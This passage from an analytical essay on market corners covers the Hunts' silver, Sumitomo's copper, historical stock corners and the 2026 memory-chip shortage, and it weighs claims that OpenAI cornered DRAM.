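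Without the exchanges' rules, the Hunts might well have kept going for longer, since each rise in the price gave them more cash to buy with, but it is hard to see how they could have lasted for years. To hold the price up in 1980, somebody had to absorb a surplus about as large as the Hunts' entire position. At $35 an ounce, 207 million ounces would have cost $7.2 billion, and a price that high would surely have drawn out even more scrap. Borrowing was also expensive. American Heritage's *The Corners of Wall and Broad* (2025) puts the prime rate, which banks charge their best customers, at over 19 per cent. At 19 per cent, interest on the $1.4 billion debt would have been about $270 million a year, and the bullion earned no income.

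So the corner was probably self-limiting, but it did not fail entirely on its own. Comex determined when the price stopped rising, and the Hunts' debts made the fall much worse.

### Did the Hunts move the price?

Some economists doubt that there was a corner. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunts Deny Manipulating Silver Prices* reports that the Hunts' lawyers blamed the price rise on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Iranian revolution and other world events. The Silver Institute describes a worldwide rush by investors to buy silver and thinks that accounts of the period pay too much attention to a few rich buyers.

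The economist Andrew Kleit, whose book the Cato Institute reviewed, argues that the Hunts held no more than 1.5 per cent of the world's silver. The SEC puts their share of world stocks at about 15 per cent. The SEC relied on a dealer's estimate that world stocks were 1.3 billion ounces, while Kleit's percentage implies about 13 billion, which presumably includes silverware and jewellery. There is good reason to exclude these items, at least over a few months, because the queue at the refineries limited how quickly they could be turned into bullion. The Hunts were very large in the market that mattered to short sellers. Their futures covered an amount of silver equal to 76 per cent of the certified stocks in the two exchanges' warehouses.

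In *Revisiting the Silver Crisis* (2023), a statistical study, Bredin, Potì and Salvador reach a conclusion closer to Kleit's. They modelled the price as the result of trading by long-term investors, speculators and manipulators, and found very little manipulation in the years before the crash. But they define a manipulator as an irrational trader who expects the price to move in the opposite direction from a rational forecast. Somebody who buys up deliverable silver and correctly expects this to raise the price would seem to count as a speculator in their model, so the study is weaker evidence about corners than its conclusion suggests.

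Better evidence for the sceptics is that silver rose back to $25 in September 1980, when Iraq and Iran went to war and the Hunts were no longer buying. World events could clearly move the price a long way, but $25 was only half the $50 peak, and most of the Hunts' silver was still off the market.

In 1988 a jury found the brothers liable for manipulating and monopolising the market, and Minpeco won a judgment of more than $132 million. Judge Lasker refused to overturn the verdict in *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*. He thought a reasonable jury could accept that the relevant market was three futures contracts and the silver in the exchanges' warehouses, since an expert had testified that other silver took weeks to process. The Hunts very likely caused a good part of the rise from $9 to $50, but attributing all of it to them would overstate the evidence.

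### The rescue loan

Few of the lenders had asked many questions. When Hutton agreed to lend Bunker Hunt up to $100 million, the form he had filled in listed assets of $400 million, and the section for debts was blank. For details of his accounts with other brokers, he had written only "Bache". A member of Hutton's credit committee later told the SEC that the committee had never seriously considered a forced sale.

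Bache was in the most danger. On 28 March, after it had sold most of the Hunts' futures, their accounts were still $55 million short. A month earlier, its main brokerage business had held only $38 million more capital than the rules required. Bache had also funded its loans to the Hunts by borrowing from banks, with the Hunts' silver as collateral, and when the silver lost value, some of those banks wanted their money back.

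Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, first heard of the danger on 26 March, when a brokerage house telephoned him. A month later, Volcker (1980) told Congress that market discipline was the best defence against corners. It had stopped the Hunts, but it had also nearly ruined their lenders, and Volcker warned in the same testimony that the failure of the firms involved could have caused severe financial disturbances.

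The creditors therefore had good reason to avoid a fire sale. Engelhard released the Hunts from their silver purchase in return for a fifth of their oil interests in the Beaufort Sea, off Arctic Canada, and the 8.5 million ounces of silver it already held as collateral. Thirteen banks then lent $1.1 billion to Placid Oil, which belonged to the Hunt family's trusts, and Placid paid off the brothers' silver debts. The brothers' remaining silver went into a partnership that Placid controlled. Volcker did not object, provided the Hunts stayed out of commodity speculation until they had repaid the loan.

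The lenders got their money back because the Hunts owned a great deal besides silver. A borrower whose only collateral was the asset that had crashed, whether silver or AI chips, could not have offered them the same security. The Hunts' oil was also uncertain security. The loan documents valued the brothers' remaining Beaufort Sea interests at $2.3 billion, while a bank's estimate from late March implied only about $400 million. The price of oil halved in 1986, and the brothers later had to seek protection from their creditors. Waiting for silver to recover would not have saved them either, since it cost $5.64 an ounce in December 1989 (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

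## Sumitomo's copper position, and how often corners succeed

Secrétan and the Hunts lost a great deal of money on their corners. Yasuo Hamanaka's case is less clear evidence that corners always ruin the people who attempt them. He ran the copper team at Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, from August 1987 until May 1996. In late 1995 he and his partners controlled nearly all the copper in London Metal Exchange (LME) warehouses. Sumitomo eventually lost $2.6 billion, but the copper price stayed high until the company removed him from the job.

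### How Hamanaka controlled the copper

Sumitomo's copper team was already losing money around the time Hamanaka took it over. According to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation*, a 1998 settlement order, he tried to win the money back by speculating in futures. He kept these trades out of the company's books and recorded them in personal notebooks.

In late 1993 Hamanaka began signing supply contracts with Global Minerals & Metals, a new copper merchant in New York. Sumitomo agreed to buy 1.194 million tons between 1994 and 1997, at the market price or a fixed minimum, whichever was higher. Like Secrétan, Hamanaka had protected his supplier against a fall in the price. When the market price was above the minimum, the merchant paid back 30 per cent of the difference. If the minimum was $2,000 a ton, for example, Sumitomo would pay $2,500 and get $150 back when the market price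 was $2,500, but would still pay $2,000 when it was $1,700.

The contracts also gave Hamanaka an excuse to hold a lot of copper, supposedly for customers. But Sumitomo immediately resold half the copper due in 1995 and 1996 to the merchant's own supplier. He let the merchant's staff trade in Sumitomo's name and on its credit, and forged his superiors' signatures on the paperwork.

By the end of September 1995 the partners held about half of the copper in the LME's warehouses and contracts to buy nearly 2 million tons. In October they began taking delivery of more copper. LME copper changes hands through warrants, which are warehouse receipts, and each contract is for 25 tons. On 24 November the partners held 8,098 of the 8,666 warrants in existence, or 93 per cent, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Global Minerals & Metals Corp*. At times that autumn they held all of them.

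This was only about 200,000 tons of copper. The partners' contracts in September had covered roughly nine times as much as the warehouses contained in November, so most of the people who had promised them copper had to bring it in from elsewhere or pay to get out of their contracts. Traders moved some copper from Comex warehouses in Arizona to an LME warehouse in Long Beach, California, but the partners bought up the stocks there too.

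### Who financed it

Copper for immediate delivery eventually cost over $300 a ton more than copper for later delivery. Hamanaka could therefore sell a ton immediately and agree to buy a ton back in three months for $300 less, which metal traders call lending. If he lent 10,000 tons on those terms, he would make $3 million and get the copper back. A hoard of metal can therefore earn an income, at least for a while. But this income came from the traders he was squeezing, and every ton he lent made copper less scarce. The partners lent or sold only a small part of what they held.

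Two subsidiaries of the American bank Merrill Lynch provided more than $500 million. Each day Merrill bought copper that was due for delivery to the partners and sold it back to them for the next day, charging 70 cents a ton, or $140,000 a day on 200,000 tons. Merrill owned the copper overnight and lent some of it out, so it profited from the squeeze as well as from the financing.

The partners told Merrill that they were looking through the warrants for high-quality copper to ship to Sumitomo. Merrill approved a $100 million credit line for this, which the partners never used. The CFTC found that some of the responsible staff at Merrill had correctly concluded that the partners had no commercial need for the copper. The Hunts' lenders had asked too few questions, but these staff knew roughly what was happening and carried on. Lenders are a weak check on a corner if they share in the profits.

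The CFTC (1998) announced a $150 million settlement with Sumitomo and set aside $25 million of it for up to four years to compensate victims. Merrill paid a $15 million penalty in 1999. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. A Japanese court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison.

The price of copper fell from about $2,800 a ton to below $2,000 after Sumitomo announced that it had dismissed its trader, Yasuo Hamanaka. If he still held contracts for 2 million tons, a fall of $800 a ton would have cost the company $1.6 billion, well over half of its total loss.

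The corner lasted about half a year if one counts only the time the partners dominated warehouse stocks, but they had been discussing ways to raise the price since February 1994. The CFTC believed that the misconduct went back much further.

### Krugman's argument

The economist Paul Krugman argued in Slate in 1996, soon after the losses became public, that Hamanaka's early success was more disturbing than his eventual failure, because the corner had worked for years and made huge profits. He argued that a skilled cornerer gains far more from the high price than he loses on the goods he has to sell afterwards. Krugman thought Hamanaka failed only because he would not sell any copper at a loss and tried to drive the price up again instead.

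Krugman argued against the belief that markets automatically punish people like Hamanaka. He suspected that regulators had been slow to act because of this belief and because of confusion over whether Japan, Britain or the United States was responsible.

He did not think a corner could last, calling it "necessarily a sometime thing", but he argued that it can end without ruining the person who ran it. Likewise, a dominant position in AI compute or data may be self-limiting and still be well worth having while it lasts.

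But Krugman's view that Hamanaka was carrying out a deliberate company strategy looks less convincing in light of what came out later. The CFTC made no finding about what Hamanaka's superiors knew, but it described secret losses and forged signatures. It also said that the $125 million civil penalty was close to what Sumitomo had gained from the manipulation. That gain is about a twentieth of what Sumitomo lost, but it covers only 1995 and 1996, so there may have been larger profits before then.

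The secret losses also make it harder to believe that Hamanaka could have got out of his position. Closing it at a loss would have risked exposing what he had hidden, and selling so much copper would have pushed the price down further. A trader with less to hide and a smaller position might well have been able to get out.

### Being right too early

Many people in the copper market knew the price was too high. Krugman reports that the hedge fund manager George Soros was among those who sold copper futures heavily because they expected the price to plunge. The price did plunge, but Soros had given up a few months earlier, apparently intimidated by Sumitomo's resources.

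Waiting for the price to fall was expensive. Suppose a fund thinks copper is overpriced at $2,800 a ton. Because of the $300 gap, it can sell copper for delivery in three months at only $2,500. If the price is still $2,800 then, the fund loses $300 a ton. It makes the same bet again and loses another $300. It bets a third time, the price drops to $2,000, and it makes $500. The fund was right that copper was overpriced but still lost $100 a ton. If it had run out of money after the second bet, it would have lost $600 a ton.

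*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why this problem is so common. Professional traders mostly bet with other people's money. When a bet goes badly, their investors can't easily tell whether the trader is early or wrong, so many of them withdraw. The trader may then have to close the bet when the price is furthest from its proper level and the bet is most attractive.

Prices can stay wrong even when nobody is manipulating them and the mistake is obvious. Gromb and Vayanos give the example of 3Com, a technology company that sold 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm to the public in March 2000. 3Com promised to give its shareholders about one and a half Palm shares for every 3Com share later that year. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. That price implied that the rest of 3Com's business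 was worth minus $22 billion, and the mispricing lasted about two months.

So a high price is not good evidence that informed traders agree with it, because they may have bet against it and run out of money.

### Fourteen corners

Allen and colleagues tried to study corners more systematically. They started with a 1972 chronology of the American stock market, checked its corners against five other histories and dropped those they could not confirm. They found no trading data from before 1863, which left thirteen corners between 1863 and 1928, twelve in shares and one in gold. They added the Hunts' silver corner of 1980 and classed ten of the fourteen as successful.

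All ten corners were in shares. The railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt carried out two of them in the Harlem Railway. In 1863 members of New York's city council sold its shares short, planning to profit by repealing an ordinance that had let the company build a streetcar line. Vanderbilt secretly bought all the shares and made the council members settle at $179 a share. In 1864 he and his allies ended up with 137,000 Harlem shares when only 110,000 existed, because short sellers had sold them shares they did not have. Vanderbilt reportedly wanted to push the price to $1,000, but dropped the idea when he learned it would bankrupt almost every broker on Wall Street.

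Vanderbilt failed in March 1868, when he tried to take control of the Erie Railroad. The main short seller, Daniel Drew, was a director of the company. After Vanderbilt had spent $7 million, Drew converted a hidden issue of bonds into new shares and flooded the market with them.

Shares are probably easier to corner than metals. When a metal's price rises, people sell scrap from their homes and companies open new mines, but usually only the company itself can issue more of its shares. AI chips are closer to copper in this respect because other firms can build more of them.

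Both commodity corners failed. In 1869 the financier Jay Gould built up a position of $50 million in gold, although only about $20 million was in circulation. The government held another $75 million. Gould lobbied officials, and for a time President Grant, to keep the price high. On 24 September his friends' buying pushed the price from 140 to 160, but it fell back to 140 when the government sold gold.

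Prices usually fell soon after successful corners too. In Allen and colleagues' figures, the price in the ten successful cases rose by an average of 4.3 per cent a day over the ten days before the corner and the day itself. In the eight cases for which they had data, it fell by an average of 3.9 per cent a day over the next ten days. Two railways, Northwestern and Northern Pacific, account for much of the rise and fall. Without them, prices rose by an average of 2.6 per cent a day and then fell by 1.6 per cent. In the four failed corners, prices rose by an average of 0.9 per cent a day and then fell by 0.8 per cent.

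The price of a cornered share therefore tends to correct very quickly, but only after the short sellers have paid to settle.

### Control of the shares is not profit

Allen and colleagues call a corner successful if the holder controlled almost all the shares available to trade and could dictate the price, but they did not measure whether he made money.

Allan Ryan had a controlling interest in the carmaker Stutz, whose shares rose from $100 to $134 early in 1920. When he heard that others were selling them short, he borrowed heavily to buy more, and by late March the price had reached $391. The short sellers had to borrow shares from Ryan because he owned nearly all of them. On 31 March the New York Stock Exchange, some of whose prominent members were among the short sellers, suspended trading in Stutz. In April the short sellers settled with Ryan at $550 a share. He had beaten them, but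 he still had a large debt and no exchange on which to sell his remaining shares.

Clarence Saunders, president of the grocery chain Piggly Wiggly, did worse. He planned to issue new shares and hired a well-known speculator, Jesse Livermore, to push up the price first. The rise attracted short sellers. By March 1923 Saunders owned almost all the available shares and had cornered the short sellers. He cancelled the new shares, giving up the chance to sell them at a high price, because he hoped to make more money from the squeeze. The price jumped $50 in a day, but the next day the exchange delisted Piggly Wiggly and let the short sellers close their positions at a nominal price.

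Both cases count as successes, but the figures for average price falls after successful corners exclude them because the exchange had stopped trading in the shares.

Two other successes were accidents. In 1901 J. P. Morgan and a group led by Edward Harriman were fighting each other for control of the Northern Pacific railway, and together they bought so many shares that short sellers could not find any. The price rose from $170 to $1,000 in a day. Short sellers sold their other shares to raise money, and an index of railway shares fell by 7.7 per cent. Morgan and Harriman let them settle at $150. In 1928 a group buying shares in the Radio Corporation of America cornered the market but never demanded a settlement.

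A failed corner did not always ruin the person who attempted it. Gould suspected the government was about to act, so he secretly sold his gold while urging his friends to keep buying.

### Why anyone sells to a cornerer

It seems odd that people kept selling short if corners were common. The published version of the study by Allen and colleagues, from 2006, includes a model in which this is rational. As Pirrong describes it, ordinary investors see a high share price but can't tell whether the company is doing well or its shares are merely scarce. Better-informed traders sell the shares short when they know the company is doing badly. The manipulator has the same information, so he knows when they have done this. He buys all the ordinary investors' shares and squeezes the short sellers, unless new shares become available and break the corner.

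The short sellers accept this risk because they make money the rest of the time. If a short sale earns $10 normally and loses $30 in a corner, short selling is profitable on average as long as fewer than one in four sales ends in a corner. So corners can keep happening even though everybody knows about them.

Pirrong points out that, oddly, manipulation makes nobody worse off in the model. The ordinary investors are happy to sell because they dislike risk, and don't ask for a higher price even though a corner may be coming. In reality they probably would, and the manipulator would make less.

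*Cornered* (Pirrong, 2007) offers a different explanation. Many short sellers are merchants and producers who own a commodity and sell futures to protect against a fall in its price. They will pay for that protection, so a large speculator can profitably buy from them even when everybody can see his position. He then squeezes them only if supply turns out tight.

In the earlier supply and demand example, a squeeze was profitable only for a trader with more than 250 contracts, so a trader with 240 would normally not attempt one. But if something adds more than 3.33 to the cost of supplying each unit, raising the ordinary price from 10 to above 12, then 240 contracts are enough. A trader who waits for such an opportunity will fail less often than one who, like Secrétan, has to hold the price up whatever happens to supply. A large position can also be harmless for years and then become powerful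 in a shortage.

### The corners nobody recorded

Ten of the fourteen corners succeeded, but that rate of about 70 per cent is partly a result of how a corner was defined. The chronology that Allen and colleagues started from defines it as a situation in which somebody holds virtually all of the available shares and can dictate the price, so somebody who tried to reach that position and gave up halfway would usually not appear in it.

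There is also a bias in the other direction, toward corners that failed. Secrétan, the Hunts and Hamanaka are famous because they lost enormous sums, and much of what we know about them comes from liquidators, courts and regulators. A trader who squeezed a market for a few weeks and then sold out would leave much less evidence. For example, Pirrong thinks there is strong evidence of a powerful squeeze in cocoa in July 2010, but Britain brought no case over it. By his account, as of 2017 the CFTC had won only one manipulation case in court, and that case did not involve a corner.

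Pirrong's count of 124 American corners and squeezes, more than two a year, is a better guide to how common they were. In *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (1995), he argues that exchanges had weak incentives to prevent them, partly because members ignored much of the harm to other traders and because dissatisfied customers had few other exchanges to go to.

Allen and colleagues think corners happened so often because they were profitable. That is plausible, but traders may also have kept overestimating their chances, and nobody knows how many attempts there were. Still, it is hard to believe that corners reliably destroy the people who try them, because traders would probably have learned this well before the hundredth corner.

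## Memory chips: OpenAI's letters of intent and the shortage of 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans with Samsung and SK Hynix, the world's two largest makers of memory chips, for up to 900,000 wafers a month. News reports put this at 40 per cent of world output. Over the next year the price of a standard memory chip rose more than fivefold, and some commentators accused OpenAI of cornering the market. But OpenAI had signed only letters of intent, whereas Secrétan, the Hunts and Hamanaka had bought metal or signed binding contracts for it.

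### What the companies signed

OpenAI (2025) described 900,000 wafers a month as a production target for Samsung and SK Hynix. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a manufacturer makes hundreds of chips at once. Samsung (2025) said that it would help meet OpenAI's demand, which might reach "up to" that number. SK Group (2025) left the actual volumes for later discussions, and none of the three companies announced an order. SK Group also said that 900,000 wafers a month was more than double the industry's capacity for high-bandwidth memory, the type it planned to supply, so nobody could have delivered that many at the time.

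The number almost certainly refers to 2029. *Stargate Deepens Samsung-OpenAI Partnership* reports that Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, gave that year when the companies announced the agreements. 매일경제's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips to OpenAI* also gives 2029.

This makes the 40 per cent figure misleading. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* traces it to a Tom's Hardware article that cited Reuters. The figure implies world output of 2.25 million wafers a month, which seems to be roughly the industry's capacity when the companies signed. If output grows by a third by 2029, 900,000 wafers will be 30 per cent of it. Repetition has nevertheless made the claim sound firmer. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI had reportedly "secured" the wafers.

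Thirteen months after the signing, OpenAI had not announced a purchase under the letters. Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, called the number a target, not a binding order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives in South Korea at the end of October 2026, but TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported no new memory deal. OpenAI may get memory in other ways. Samsung said in the summer of 2026 that it was close to signing contracts with five AI customers. People in the industry think OpenAI could be one of them, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*. OpenAI also rents much of its computing capacity from companies that buy their own memory.

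### Two products from the same wafers

DRAM, or dynamic random access memory, is the working memory of almost every computer and phone. It holds the data that a processor is using. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips connected through tiny vertical channels. Manufacturers place the stack beside an AI accelerator, which can then fetch data much faster and with less energy than from ordinary DRAM.

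A wafer used for HBM cannot be used for laptop memory. HBM also needs more silicon for the same amount of memory, because the channels take up space and one faulty layer can spoil a stack. Burch (2026) estimates in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* that the HBM on one Nvidia board takes about 30 per cent of a wafer, while the board's larger amount of ordinary memory, 480 gigabytes, takes only about 20 per cent.

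When AI companies wanted more HBM, the factories made less of everything else. But the resulting shortage of ordinary DRAM raised its margins, which overtook those of HBM at the end of 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026). The makers then no longer had an obvious reason to keep moving wafers to HBM.

### The price rise

Memory chip prices started rising before OpenAI signed its letters of intent. Burch reports that Micron, the third large maker, raised its prices by 30 per cent in September 2025. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that by November the makers had almost run out of stock, and that other buyers were having to raise their offers because cloud companies were willing to pay more. In the first quarter of 2026 prices rose by 80 to 90 per cent. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 in October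 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

Counterpoint, another research firm, estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. Shipments rose by about 4 per cent from the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). The two percentages cover different periods, though they often appear side by side.

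Choi (2026) reported in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that revenue from flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, rose by about 400 per cent over a year while shipments rose by 14 per cent. The average price therefore more than quadrupled. Part of that increase reflects a shift towards expensive drives for data centres, but shipments still responded very little to the higher price. In Secrétan's time, a doubling of the copper price raised mine output by about 15 per cent.

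By late 2026 the rise was slowing. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to go up by 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter, and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the firm's forecasts for each quarter of 2027. Compounded, those forecasts imply that prices at the end of 2027 would be 8 to 31 per cent higher than a year earlier, which would be a much slower rise but not yet a correction.

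### The case that OpenAI cornered memory

Burch, who writes for the research arm of a venture capital firm, argues that OpenAI is cornering the memory market. She calculates that OpenAI would get 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, while a full 10 gigawatts of Stargate, its data-centre project, would need about 3 million. She suggests that OpenAI might want the rest to stop people from running AI models on their own phones and laptops. Even a small model can need 14 gigabytes of memory, and iPhones have had at most 12. If memory stays scarce, people will have to keep renting AI from companies like OpenAI.

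She presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that OpenAI may simply have been planning ahead. She writes that the project needs 3 million boards and that each takes half a wafer, but that comes to 1.5 million wafers, not 3 million. That mistake weakens her own argument, but she also makes two that favour it. She treats the 900,000 wafers as an order, and she compares a target for 2029 with the needs of 2025 hardware. Nvidia's newer design has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for each central processor, about three times as much as before, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). If a wafer holds no more memory than it used to, this change alone raises a board's needs from half a wafer to more than nine tenths.

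There is also little sign that anyone withheld memory from use. Burch herself reports that DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Customers could be hoarding memory in their own warehouses, where it would be harder to see, but CSIS cites a projection that data centres would consume about 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026. SK Hynix told investors that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, though some of that demand is probably inflated, since buyers who expect to get half of what they request have a good reason to request double.

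Companies other than OpenAI did most of the bidding that pushed up the price. In the third quarter of 2026, the main cause was extra orders for server memory from North American cloud companies that had already signed long-term agreements, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, and expected their total spending to grow by half in 2027. These figures imply that memory would absorb all of the growth and that spending on everything else would fall by about a tenth.

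SK Hynix's letter was about HBM, but revenue from the ordinary DRAM used in computers and servers rose sixfold in the year to the third quarter, while HBM revenue only about doubled. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which need more ordinary processors alongside the accelerators.

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand their data centre in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* (2026). If expectations about OpenAI had been holding up the price of DRAM, this should have lowered it. Instead, quarterly DRAM revenue doubled between the first quarter and the third. This is a small, rough test, because even on Burch's higher total, the cancelled 0.8 gigawatts at this one site would have needed only about 240,000 wafers, or three days of world output.

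The memory makers have made most of the money. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter was a record 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, although its phone business lost money. One industry consultant told Burch's readers, "It's literally free money." OpenAI has to pay more for its computing capacity. If scarce memory does keep people from running models at home, every company that sells AI over the internet benefits, so OpenAI would be paying for an advantage it shares with its competitors.

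The letters may still have had some effect. The Deep Dive argues that they changed the makers' priorities without obliging OpenAI to buy anything, and points out that Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, two months later. That is possible, but Micron was not a party to the letters and attributed the closure to growing demand from data centres in general. Altman said on a podcast in 2026 that it was "quite terrible" for so much of the world's DRAM to sit in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context. The remark shows at most that he would like the memory to go elsewhere, as would anyone trying to buy more of it.

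### Why the makers did not simply produce more

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. According to CSIS, a new factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. The owner has to build a cleanroom, install hundreds of machines and adjust the process until most of the chips work. Existing factories can increase their output by moving to more advanced processes, which fit more memory on each wafer, but some of that gain goes into HBM.

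Copper buyers in 1888 could also turn to scrap, but a new server usually can't use memory modules from an old one because each generation needs a different socket. The large memory makers used to sell their old factory machines to cheaper competitors, which provided another source of supply. Burch reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began storing these machines instead, because they feared American retaliation if the equipment reached companies with ties to China.

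The makers had their own reasons for caution. In past booms they all built factories, and two or three years later a glut of memory made prices collapse. This happened after the 2018 boom and again in 2023. A company that went through those years will want firm orders before it spends $20 billion, and it earns record profits while it waits. This is a form of restraint, but it doesn't require collusion or idle factories.

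Shifting production from one type of memory to another helped some buyers and hurt others. Samsung switched some of its flash production to DRAM in late 2025, even though flash was also getting scarcer.

### Phones, PCs and the wait for new factories

High prices reduced demand, mostly among buyers who were not building AI data centres. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 per cent. Manufacturers also put less memory in each device or concentrated on expensive models, which can absorb the cost more easily. Some data-centre buyers also economised by choosing smaller memory modules, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). In June 2026 a group of American trade associations, including carmakers, medical-device makers and retailers, asked the government to act on the shortage.

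The cloud companies, unlike a buyer trying to corner the market, had a use for the chips that phone and PC makers gave up, so weaker consumer demand did little to lower the price. It may do more from now on because phone and PC makers are close to the most they can pay. TrendForce gives that limit as one reason prices are rising more slowly.

Smaller manufacturers have gained from the shortage. Nanya, a Taiwanese maker of older types of DRAM, increased its revenue by 60 per cent in the third quarter, and Winbond and PSMC also grew very quickly. But the three together had only about 3 per cent of DRAM revenue, and much of their growth came from higher prices.

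Chinese entrants are larger. YMTC shipped 16 per cent of the world's flash memory in the third quarter, up nearly four percentage points from a year earlier, according to 蕃新聞's *第三季全球NAND營收季增23%創新高 Samsung居首* (2026). It earned only 13 per cent of the revenue because it sells less to data centres, where prices are highest. The main Chinese DRAM maker, CXMT, saw its share of DRAM revenue fall from 10 to 9 per cent between the second and third quarters. Its sales probably still grew, since the market grew by about a quarter. CXMT now earns more from servers than from phones, but there is no sign yet that it is breaking the big three's hold on DRAM.

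Most of the relief will have to come from new factories. SK Hynix expects a large plant that was already under construction when the shortage began to start operating in February 2027, 17 months after Micron's price rise. A Counterpoint research director expects new output from SK Hynix and Micron starting in 2027, and from Samsung and CXMT in 2028. He thinks the added supply could cut prices by 20 to 30 per cent in 2028, when the big technology companies may also stop increasing their capital spending (황, 2026, *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*). He does not expect a glut, because phone makers and carmakers would take the chips they are now going without.

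If the standard chip's price fell 30 per cent from $48, it would be about $34, still nearly four times its price in October 2025. Supply is responding, but on these forecasts it will have taken about three years to reverse even part of the rise. SK Hynix and Samsung have both said the shortage will last until 2028. They have an interest in saying so, since customers who expect years of scarcity are more likely to sign long contracts.

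### The long-term agreements

Long-term agreements covered 20 to 30 per cent of the industry's capacity in 2023–25, according to a Goldman Sachs comparison described in 虎嗅网's *详解存储长协* (2026). Citing supply-chain sources, Han (2026) reported in *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* that by September 2026 the two Korean makers had set aside about 70 per cent of their capacity for them, and Micron about 60 per cent. Some of these figures may include plans as well as signed contracts. Samsung said in the summer that it was aiming for 60 to 70 per cent, when it had signed five large data-centre customers and was still negotiating with five more.

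Buyers without contracts bear any shortfall in full. Suppose customers with contracts have reserved 70 of every 100 chips planned, but only 94 are made. The other buyers get 24 instead of 30, a fifth less.

Older agreements lasted a year and did not force anybody to buy. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, called them handshake deals, as 박 (2026), in *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*, reported. The new ones are much stricter:

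| Maker | Length | Price | What customers have put up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Five years, extended every year | Can fall by at most 5% a quarter, with no limit on rises | Prepayments |
| SK Hynix | Usually five years | Follows the market, with no ceiling | Deposits that vary by customer |
| Micron | Mostly to the end of 2030 | Mostly between a floor and a ceiling | $22 billion, of which $18 billion is cash |
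| SanDisk (flash) | Just over four years on average | Has a floor | Guarantees of more than $11 billion |

The Samsung and SK Hynix prices from the Goldman Sachs comparison are hard to reconcile with TrendForce's view that price ceilings cover nearly half of the volumes customers buy. Micron has only about a fifth of the DRAM market, so its ceilings alone cannot account for that much. Samsung and SK Hynix may have given some customers better terms than the comparison suggests.

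If demand falls, Micron's customers bear the first losses, because their contracts are take-or-pay. Mehrotra says the contracts have no clause that lets a customer leave, and that Micron's profit margin at the floor price would be well above any previous peak.

Samsung's limit on price falls could be expensive for customers in a crash. Suppose a customer pays 100 a quarter for a fixed quantity and the market price suddenly halves. If the contract price can drop by only 5 per cent a quarter, it takes 14 quarters to fall to the market price. Over the first 13, the customer pays about 925, while a competitor without a contract pays 650. The customer overpays by much less when the market price falls more slowly. If it dropped by 30 per cent over a year, the contract price could drop by 19 per cent in the same time and would reach the market price three quarters later.

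### Could the buyers end as Secrétan did?

The memory buyers have promised to take set quantities, so unlike Secrétan, they do not have to buy whatever their suppliers can produce. The prices they pay can also fall, at least gradually, and they are using the chips.

Most of these buyers can also afford a bad contract. Fourteen of Micron's agreements have a combined minimum value of about $100 billion, or roughly $20 billion a year. CSIS estimates that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend about $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026. However, these companies have less to spare than they used to. Counterpoint's research director estimates that big technology companies now put more than 80 per cent of their operating cash flow into capital spending, up from less than half in the past. At Microsoft the figure is 96 per cent.

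A smaller company that had funded such a contract with borrowed or investors' money would be in a weaker position, especially if demand for AI fell everywhere at once. It could try to resell its spare memory, but the most likely buyers of server modules would be other data-centre owners, who would also have too much.

No downturn has yet tested the makers' contracts. Micron's customers have put up $22 billion against that minimum of about $100 billion, so most of the money depends on their ability to pay and on Micron's willingness to enforce the contracts against customers it will need later. The contracts also encourage the makers to build factories they might otherwise have considered too risky, which makes an eventual fall in prices more likely.

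OpenAI's letters carry no such risk, because they do not oblige it to buy. If its plans shrink, it can decline the 900,000 wafers. But Samsung and SK Hynix are just as free to sell the chips to other customers. SK Hynix says that contracts and negotiations with customers already account for nearly all its production through 2029, the year of OpenAI's target.

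## Nvidia's share of AI chips and its customers' search for substitutes

Much of the memory that became so expensive in 2026 is installed beside accelerators that Nvidia designs and pays other companies to manufacture. Nvidia is a dominant producer, so it has no hoard to sell off. Nvidia (2026) reported $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July, about four months' worth at its current rate of sales. Its position can weaken only if customers buy fewer chips or buy them from another company.

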